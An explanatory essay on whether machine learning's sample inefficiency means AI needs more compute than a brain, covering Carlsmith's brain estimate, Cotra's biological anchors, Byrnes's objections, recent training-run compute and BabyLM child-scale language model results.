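# Sample inefficiency of machine learning as a reason machines may need more compute than brains

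## What does it mean to learn more or less efficiently than a brain?

In machine learning, sample efficiency is a measure of how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People are much more sample-efficient than machines. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that a child is exposed to roughly 10^7 to 10^8 words in early development, while many current large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are trained on around 10^12 to 10^13, or roughly 100,000 times as much.

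Gaps like this suggest that a machine that matches a person might need more computation than a human brain performs. If the machine learns less from each example, it needs more examples, and processing more examples takes more arithmetic. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, asks why neural networks need so much data and computation when people appear to learn from several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less data, and plausibly with less total computation too. Learning from less data and learning with less computation are separate observations.

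### Data, operations and energy

A learner is more compute-efficient if it needs fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, however much data it uses. It is more energy-efficient if it needs fewer joules to reach that level. A learner can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose two programs learn to identify birds from photographs, and both name 90% of the birds correctly. Program A needs 1,000 photographs but processes each one many times. Program B needs 100,000 photographs and processes each one once. A runs on a modern chip that performs 10^12 operations per joule, and B runs on an old chip that performs 10^10.

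| | Photographs | Operations per photograph | Total operations | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1,000 | 10^12 | 10^15 | 1,000 joules |
| Program B | 100,000 | 10^9 | 10^14 | 10,000 joules |

Program A needs a hundredth of the data that program B needs, but ten times the computation. It also uses a tenth of the energy, but only because it runs on a more efficient chip. If the two swapped chips, B would use a thousandth of the energy that A uses, even though neither program had changed.

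In real systems too, efficiency with data can differ from efficiency with computation. A computer stores text as bytes, about one per letter in English. Most language models instead work on tokens, chunks of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word (*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word). In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and token models on computer code. Each model processed the same number of symbols, and so used about the same amount of computation, but a token covered 3.7 bytes on average, so the token models saw 3.7 times as much code. Among models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the token model solved 28.7% of the problems in a programming test and the byte model 23.8%. When both kinds had seen the same amount of code, the byte models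 did better, because they had spent more computation on each line. Which kind is more efficient therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in data or computation. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) treats efficiency comparisons as meaningful only when researchers report both.

### Operations, parameters and loss

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP is the total number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. The two are easy to confuse because the plural of FLOP is often written "FLOPs".

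An example helps explain the other terms. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) describes a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. People often loosely compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction across which one nerve cell signals to another. The model's training began with pretraining, which adjusted its parameters to make it better at predicting text, using 33 trillion tokens. Later training included reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, such as by writing an answer or making a move in a game, and receives a reward that depends on the result. Training then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely.

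Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as training data grows, and researchers fit the decline with a formula that they call a scaling law. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives the part that concerns data:

L = E + B / D^β

L is the loss and D the amount of training data. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes, and B and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Solving for D gives the data that a learner needs to reach a given loss:

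D = (B / (L − E))^(1/β)

Of two learners that reach the same loss L, the one that needs less data D is more sample-efficient. If the exponent β were 0.3, halving the removable part of the loss would take about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3)). If two learners have different values of β, the ratio between the amounts of data they need depends on the level of performance at which they are compared, so no single number can describe the gap between them.

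### Training a system and running it

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total amount of arithmetic over an entire training run. It is measured in FLOP, and the developer pays for it once. Running compute, also called inference compute, is the FLOP/s that a trained system needs to operate, and someone pays for it as long as the system is in use. The two can differ greatly. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

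A language model performs roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token in use, and six for each token in training, according to a common rule of thumb. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about 10^11 FLOP per token in use and about 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. The rule omits some computation, such as the extra operations that long texts require. Heavy spending on training can still make commercial sense. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a company can spread the cost of what a model learns over billions of sessions, which nobody can do with the education of one employee.

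A brain learns while it works, using the same tissue for both, and has no separate training phase. One estimate of its operations per second therefore has to serve as the benchmark for both running and training compute. The estimate can be used directly for running compute, but for training compute it is multiplied by the time a person takes to grow up.

### How many operations a brain is worth

Most of this discussion starts from Carlsmith's estimate. He consulted more than 30 experts while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

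The estimate relies mainly on a multiplication set out in Open Philanthropy's shorter summary of the work. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which is lower than many earlier estimates assumed. Synapses therefore receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

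The budget also has to cover learning, meaning the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons. Carlsmith thought that plausible models of learning fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, but he named learning as a significant source of uncertainty. That uncertainty directly affects any comparison of how brains and machines learn.

Carlsmith checked the result against other methods. One takes the compute needed to roughly do the job of one part of the nervous system and scales it up to the whole brain. Scaling up from the retina gives between 10^12 and 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the model of the retina used, so this method does not narrow the estimate much. Another method uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information, and from this he calculates that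 an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. This is not a strict upper limit on what a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP.

When people say that a brain "performs 10^15 operations per second", they are using shorthand for Carlsmith's estimate of how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to do the brain's job. A brain does not perform floating-point arithmetic, and Carlsmith denied that his figure was the brain's "equivalent". He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not whether a better engineer could manage with fewer. He also found the arguments for going below his range more compelling than those for going above it.

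Machines look much worse when efficiency is measured by energy use. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, assumed hardware that performs about five billion operations per joule. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would draw 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. Chips designed for AI are now considerably more efficient. The comparison also measures only the electricity used per operation, which has no bearing on how many operations learning takes.

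### Lifetime compute

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has a lifetime compute, from birth to adulthood, of about 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so lifetime compute could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Estimates of lifetime compute depend much more on the brain's assumed FLOP/s than on the age at which counting stops. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the best-known forecast built on this quantity, counts from birth to 32, and stopping at 18 would remove less than half of the total. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gets a narrower range of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, but only because it starts from a brain range of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is narrower than Carlsmith's. His outlying figure of 10^21 FLOP/s would imply a lifetime total of 10^30 FLOP.

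Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute, a thousand times the low end of the range, and a tenth of the high end. We therefore don't yet know enough about the brain to tell whether developers have already used more computation on one model than a brain uses in growing up.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the inference from data to hardware looks like this:

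1. A brain performs X operations.
2. To acquire the same skill, a machine needs more data than a person does.
3. Learning from more data takes more operations.
4. Therefore a machine needs more than X operations to match a person.

The argument is ambiguous because X can stand for either of two quantities. If X is lifetime compute, the conclusion is that training a machine to a human level takes more than about 10^24 FLOP. If X is the brain's rate of operation, the conclusion is that running a human-level machine takes more than about 10^15 FLOP/s.

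Either claim could be true without the other, and their consequences would be very different. Suppose a data centre completes a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, which means it performs 10^18 FLOP/s. If the trained system needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, the same machines can run a thousand copies of it once training ends, but they can run only one if it needs 10^18 FLOP/s.

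The premises also support the claim about training better than the claim about running. Premises 2 and 3 concern learning, so they bear directly only on training, and even there premise 3 needs a further assumption. Total operations equal the number of examples multiplied by the operations per example, so more examples mean more operations only if the operations per example do not fall enough to compensate. They did fall enough with the two bird programs, where B used a hundred times the data and a tenth of the computation. The claim about running needs an additional premise that the argument does not state, for instance that a learner that takes in more data must end up as a larger network, or that a poor learner must compute more on every task to make up for what it failed to learn.

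Premise 2 describes the methods developers use now, and better methods might overturn it. People who study the gap disagree about how much computation such methods would need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the mechanisms likely to close the gap would take more computation than today's leading systems use, both in training and in operation. This is almost the opposite of the numbered argument, because here the extra computation makes it possible to learn from less data. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm that nobody has yet found, and he guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train and run a human-level machine. In his reply to the essay, he added that his main reason for expecting so little is his estimate of how much computation the brain does, not sample efficiency.

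## How did learning efficiency enter estimates of the compute human-level AI needs?

Early forecasts of human-level AI compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain and left learning out. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up the computation that vision programs needed to do the retina's job. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used 10^16 calculations per second and expected personal computers to get there around 2020.

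Both figures are estimates of running compute, so they leave out the compute needed to train the system. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns as efficiently as a person would need about thirty years of experience to reach adulthood. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, it would have to run for thirty thousand years or use much more hardware.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) of Open Philanthropy directly estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defined TAI as a system that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, which is a more demanding target than matching one competent person. She compared the computation needed for training with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Each anchor gave her a range of possible amounts, and she weighted the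 ranges by how plausible she found them.

### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor is lifetime compute, about 10^24 FLOP. If machine learning were as efficient as human learning, a developer could train a human-level system with roughly that much compute. Cotra thought machine learning was much less efficient, so she raised the median estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP.

Her most direct evidence was how much data existing systems used. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years of nonstop reading. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played for the equivalent of 7,000 years, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals train at these games for a few years.

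Another of her reasons was that babies may be born with expectations about faces, physical objects or the structure of language, which a machine would have to learn or researchers would have to build in. A larger network also needs more compute both because it performs more operations per second of experience and because it needs more seconds of experience. She also drew on a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, of the kind one could make between a solar panel and a leaf. The artificial versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much in manufacture. She thought lifetime compute was more like the energy used in manufacture. She called the choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary and gave it a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude.

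A system that needs more data than a brain doesn't necessarily need more operations. AlphaStar's 400,000 years of play took only about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of one brain's lifetime compute. That is about 10^10 FLOP per second of play, a hundred thousandth of the brain's estimated rate. AlphaStar learned very inefficiently from experience but used relatively few operations because it was so small. Multiplying a brain's lifetime compute by a thousand makes more sense if a human-level system must be about as large as a brain and learns as inefficiently as these small systems did.

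Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She argued that if 10^24 FLOP or a little more were enough, somebody would already have trained a transformative system, because companies could have afforded it. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28. She also thought the anchor implied an implausibly sudden jump from AI that added hundreds of billions of dollars a year to AI that added hundreds of trillions.

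### The neural network anchors

Most of her weight, 65%, went to three estimates that start from the brain's speed rather than its lifetime total. The brain's FLOP/s sets the size of the network, a scaling rule turns that size into a number of training samples, and the length of each sample determines what it costs:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in one subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model does or takes in what a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples. The constants K and α, about 1,700 and 0.8, are estimated from experiments with existing networks.

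H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked almost at once, so the model's horizon may be about a second. A model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone can judge the result, and all the computation it performs in those months goes into one sample.

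Cotra worked through the case of a system that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need a network larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Learning a game takes a person several hours, and she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The calculation is then:

Samples = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

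Training FLOP = 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25

(Her printed formula uses 10^11 as the parameter count, but her total matches 3 billion parameters.) At the prices she assumed, the training would have cost $200 million in 2020. It would have involved 65 billion hours of play, or more than seven million years, to produce a system that could then master each new game in hours.

Sample efficiency thus enters this method in two places. Training requires many samples because the process is inefficient, and the finished system must be able to learn new tasks without a huge number of examples if it is to be useful as a worker. Cotra noted that stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, had been in use for decades without dramatic gains in sample efficiency. She doubted that researchers would design a much better procedure by hand. She expected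 them to use the inefficient procedure to find a network that learns efficiently by itself, an approach known as meta-learning. This leads to long horizons, because comparing how fast two networks learn complicated skills requires watching both of them learn some.

The same formula gives far larger numbers for a network the size of a brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs might be somewhat worse than nature's. She estimated that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks. The formula then gives 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or about two per parameter. If each sample lasts one second, training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

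That is 6.5 million times a brain's lifetime compute. The faster network accounts for a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of 650,000 comes from experience equivalent to 650,000 childhoods. With a horizon of a year, the total rises to 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's own medians are lower than the product of her central values because she combined whole probability distributions. They are 10^31 FLOP for short horizons (typically about half a minute), 3 × 10^34 for medium ones (about nine hours) and 10^38 for long ones (about a year).

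| Anchor | What determines the training cost | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to 32, times an inefficiency factor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
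| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The horizon length accounts for much of the spread, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She listed several ways to shorten it. A model can imitate people who already know what works, or people can reward behaviour they expect to help later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Some long tasks also consist mostly of short skills. OpenAI's Dota system trained with a horizon of about two minutes although a game lasts about twenty, and its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that the idea may offer qualitative insight but is hard to use to predict training compute numerically.

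A more basic objection to the scaling rule is that it describes the neural networks of 2020, and the brain does not follow it. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses and reaches adulthood after about 10^9 seconds, so it has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. If brains needed two samples for every synapse and received one sample per second, learning would take far longer than a lifetime. The rule may still be right about how much data gradient descent needs, but it can't establish how much data large networks need to learn in general.

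Fixing the network's size in advance also means that the estimate can rise when training becomes more efficient. Suppose researchers discover that smaller networks trained on more data perform better for the same compute. Any given ability then takes less compute to produce, but the formula's estimate goes up, because it still bases the network's size on the brain and now assumes more data per parameter. The method estimates the compute needed to train a network of a given size well, rather than the least compute needed to produce a given ability.

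### If the algorithm were like the brain's

Byrnes challenged the low weight on the lifetime anchor in 2021. He assumed for the sake of argument, without fully endorsing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep learning and simple enough for people to understand, and that somebody will eventually work it out. A machine running that algorithm on similar data should then learn about as much from each example as a brain does. The data requirements of GPT-3 and AlphaStar would be irrelevant because those systems learn differently.

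The market argument also weakens. Companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however cheap it would be to run, so the absence of a transformative system in 2020 is weak evidence about the cost of training one with better methods.

Byrnes also thought that the comparison with manufactured goods counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already accounts for the inefficiency of moving from nerve cells to silicon, and the comparison adds another factor of a thousand because human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones.

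Byrnes himself guessed that the inefficiency factor would eventually fall below one, so that a computer would need less compute than a brain uses in a lifetime. He gave the example of a circuit of some 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm, of the kind animals use for repetitive movements. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or could produce the rhythm with a single line of code that computes a sine wave. Once engineers understood what the brain's algorithm does, they could take many such shortcuts. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning a probability above about 25%, that training would then cost less than $10 million.

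He and Cotra were partly answering different questions. She estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods and a few years of further work, while he estimated the compute needed after a discovery that has no date. The evidence on data still supports a penalty for the methods she considered. The weight a forecast should give the lifetime anchor therefore depends on how likely the discovery is and whether it comes before ordinary deep learning reaches the same goal. Calling the brain's algorithm "undiscovered" answers the market argument, but it is not evidence that the algorithm exists in a form people can find.

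A similar learning algorithm also might not give similar sample efficiency. People might learn quickly because of the algorithm, or because of what else they are born with. If much of the advantage is inborn in this second sense, engineers who had copied only the algorithm would still have to supply what it lacks.

### Evolution as the comparison

A network starts training with random parameters and no abilities, while a newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection worked on for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, the compute a brain uses over a lifetime resembles the compute used in the last stage of training, and a fair comparison with training from scratch has to include evolution.

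Cotra estimated the computation evolution used by multiplying the time since the first neurons appeared by the computation all animals performed per second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that its nervous system performed 10^4 FLOP/s and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP every second, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. By this estimate, evolution used 10^17 times as much computation as one person's upbringing.

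But evolution searched inefficiently. Food and space determined the number of worms, with no pressure to save computation. Animals also die by accident, so survival is a noisy measure of how well a brain works, whereas developers can test directly for the abilities they want. As a rough check, AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with 10^23 FLOP. By this accounting, that equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution, which is too short for natural selection to produce anything that could play the game.

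Cotra therefore treated 10^41 FLOP as close to an upper bound. She gave about a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough, even with 2020 methods. Evolution also influenced her long-horizon anchor, since the human ability to learn quickly evolved over generations that each lasted months or years. But the genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes of what evolution found, so the size of evolution's search is a poor guide to how much a developer would have to reproduce.

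### Training runs beyond 10^24 FLOP

Developers have since trained many models with more compute than the central estimate for a brain's lifetime. In the table below, the figures for GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro assume six operations per active parameter per training token and use the developers' published parameter and token counts. The AlphaStar figure is Cotra's, and the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not released its own.

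| Year | Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | about 2 × 10^25 | about 20 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 4 × 10^25 | 40 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (pretraining only) | DeepSeek | 10^25 | 10 |
| 2026 | Most of the year's Claude models | Anthropic | under 10^26 | under 100 |

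The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the statement is about most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more.

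PaLM's training compute passed the central lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, but PaLM did not transform the economy. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the lifetime anchor, that this much compute would be enough with whatever methods developers had. It is consistent with adding some penalty for the inefficiency of the methods of the time, but it doesn't show how large the penalty should be, partly because the brain's lifetime compute might be as high as 10^26 FLOP, far more than PaLM used.

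These runs also have not tested the anchor as Cotra adjusted it. She assumed that better methods would halve its compute requirement every three and a half years, which lowers her median from 10^28 FLOP in 2020 to about 3 × 10^27 in 2026. Every figure in the table is at least 30 times smaller than that. But developers have moved through the range faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that combines growth in hardware and spending with improvements in methods.

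Byrnes's argument is compatible with these results for a different reason. It concerns an algorithm that none of these developers used, so their training runs do not test how much computation that algorithm would need.

The table also gives reason to doubt that machines reach human level at any fixed number of operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is stronger than Llama 3.1 405B, although its pretraining took about a quarter of the computation. Kaplan attributes the low totals at Anthropic to rapid progress in methods. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's abilities a good deal. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

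AI models also passed the brain's lifetime compute without learning from data as efficiently as a person does. At the reading speed behind Cotra's comparison, about three tokens a second, a person would need 11,000 childhoods to read the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. On the central estimate, that pretraining took only ten times as much computation as one childhood, because for each second's worth of text the model performs about a thousandth as many operations as the brain performs in a second.

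## How much more language do models need than children?

The estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text would take 11,000 childhoods to read assumes a person who reads nonstop from birth to age thirty. Children sleep, play and sit in silence, so counting the words they hear gives a larger gap between the model and a child.

### Counting a child's words

Researchers record part of what a child hears and extrapolate from it. Gilkerson and Richards (2017), in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children between 2 and 48 months old. The child usually wears a recorder in a vest pocket, and software estimates how many words adults speak within about ten feet (*How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*). The count includes conversation between adults, which the child may ignore.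 In one set of such recordings, of children aged two to four, families ranged from about 3,000 to about 45,000 adult words a day, with a mean of about 18,000.

Frank gets nearly the same figure from recordings of 42 children that people transcribed by hand. The typical rate was 1,537 words an hour, and he assumes 12 waking hours a day:

1,537 × 12 × 30.4 ≈ 561,000 words a month

In four other sets of recordings he found no clear change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months of age, so up to age three the total is roughly the monthly figure times the child's age in months. Assuming the same rate up to age 13 or 20 is a guess. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, instead used a lower bound of about 100,000 words a month, for a child who hears little talk, and an upper bound of about a million, for one who hears a lot. To the upper bound he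 added two or three books a week, or roughly 10 million words a year. The table applies these rates, and its last column includes reading from age five.

| Age | Little talk | Typical rate, speech only | Much talk, plus books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 million | 20 million | 36 million |
| 13 | 16 million | 88 million | 240 million |
| 20 | 24 million | 135 million | 390 million |

### Why published ratios disagree

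At 1.3 tokens a word, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to about 25 trillion words, and the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed come to about 230 billion. Dividing by the number of words a person has met gives very different ratios:

| Person | GPT-3 (2020) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year-old, typical rate | 11,000 | 1.3 million |
| 13-year-old, typical rate | 2,600 | 290,000 |
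| 20-year-old, typical rate | 1,700 | 190,000 |
| 20-year-old, much talk and many books | 600 | 65,000 |

There are several legitimate estimates of how much more language a model gets than a person. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, and Frank's 2023 article puts it at three to five. The estimates differ mainly because they use different models. Training text grew 110-fold between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the amount of language children hear stayed the same. Most of the remaining difference comes from the child's age and family.

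Confusing words with tokens matters less, although the number of tokens per word varies. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) turns 10 million words into 19.5 million tokens because its vocabulary splits words into smaller pieces. Some authors also count the text a developer collected, while others count the text the model processed. For GPT-3, the developer collected about 500 billion tokens and the model processed 300 billion.

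A more serious problem with these ratios is that they compare how much data learners received, not how much they needed to perform equally well. DeepSeek, for example, kept training its model after it could talk like a 13-year-old. To measure efficiency, one has to hold either performance or data constant.

### Training on a child's allowance

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The larger limit is close to the number of words a typical 13-year-old has heard, and the smaller is about 18 months' worth. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The organisers supply text, but entrants may substitute their own. A little over a quarter of the supplied text is speech to children, and the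 rest is mainly film subtitles, children's stories, simple encyclopedia articles and conversation.

Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model may process, counting repeats, to ten times the allowance. In an example from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), reading a thousand-word article ten times counts as a thousand words of data but ten thousand words of exposure. The organisers added this limit because children do not hear every sentence hundreds of times, and because repetition had favoured teams with more hardware.

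BabyLM limits models to about as many words as a child gets, but its organisers did not limit computation, partly because, by some estimates, entries are unlikely to use more than a child has available. The organisers' own model for the Strict track has about 120 million parameters and processes about 1.6 billion tokens in training. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10^18 FLOP, or a millionth of the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute.

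Most of the tests compare probabilities. In BLiMP, the main grammar test, each item is a pair of sentences such as "the dogs near the car bark" and "the dogs near the car barks", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. EWoK does the same for everyday knowledge, with plausible and implausible scenarios. Another test describes objects going in and out of boxes and offers five versions of what a box now contains. GLUE is a set of comprehension tasks that the model gets some extra training for. Other tests measure how closely a model matches human behavior, such as which words people take longest to read.

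### What worked and what failed

GPT-BERT, which trains on both predicting the next word and filling in missing words anywhere in a passage, won both tracks in 2024, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025). The organisers then made it the baseline for 2025, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the 32 new models. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat it on the language tests. The winning entry was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying numbers of words missing. It averaged 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winning model, which concentrated its training on the words it predicted worst, scored 58.3, one point above the baseline.

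Training on ten times as much data improved GPT-BERT's score less than one might expect, from 57.3 with 10 million words to 63.0 with 100 million, even though the version in the larger track also had about four times as many parameters. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training FLOP and 2025 scores in either track.

The most popular idea that year was curriculum learning, which usually means presenting easy text before hard text, but the best entries changed the model's design or its training task instead. A curriculum can still help. One model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gained 8.5 points on a supplementary test when trained with a curriculum, though it lost a little accuracy on BLiMP.

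Speech to children has no consistent advantage as training text. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia text in English, French and German and found mixed results. Training with images or with feedback from a larger model has also been disappointing. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge closed the separate tracks for both in 2026. Few people had entered, no entry trained on images had beaten the baselines, and no entry using feedback had beaten the best entry in the Strict track.

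In the 2026 results, models handle grammar respectably but do very little else well. By 6 May the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* appeared in September, the best EWoK score in the Strict track was 59.54%, less than ten points above guessing. Scores are lower with 10 million words. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives July scores for a plain GPT-2 model, an older design that the organisers use as a second baseline. It got 65% on BLiMP, 51% on EWoK and 19% on the boxes, where guessing among five answers would get 20%.

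Some of the recent gains also depend on text outside the allowance. The model in Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led the new multilingual track when they submitted it. A large language model had summarised and translated its training text. Together with a bigger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised the score by 11 points over their baseline. The rules count the words in such text, but not the words the larger model was trained on. A child's parents have also read a good deal, but an improvement of this kind is better evidence of how good training text can be than of how much a learner can extract from ordinary speech.

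### Learning from one family's conversation

The BabyLM collection is tidier and more varied than the talk in any one home. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, wore head-mounted cameras. They trained one model per family, several on mixtures of families, and one on all the transcripts, which came to 2.8 million tokens. They removed test items containing words absent from the transcripts. The table gives the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

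| Test | Average single family (142,000 tokens) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Similarity of word meanings (correlation with human ratings) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Properties of concepts | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

As language models were trained on more transcripts of talk between parents and children, their grammar improved steadily with the logarithm of the data. Their knowledge of meaning improved slowly, and their world knowledge did not change. When Feng and colleagues instead used up to 200 million words of parent-child dialogue written by GPT-4, scores rose on all four tests. They suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world, which children also learn about from books and outings. The children could also see what their parents were talking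 about, while the models had only the transcripts.

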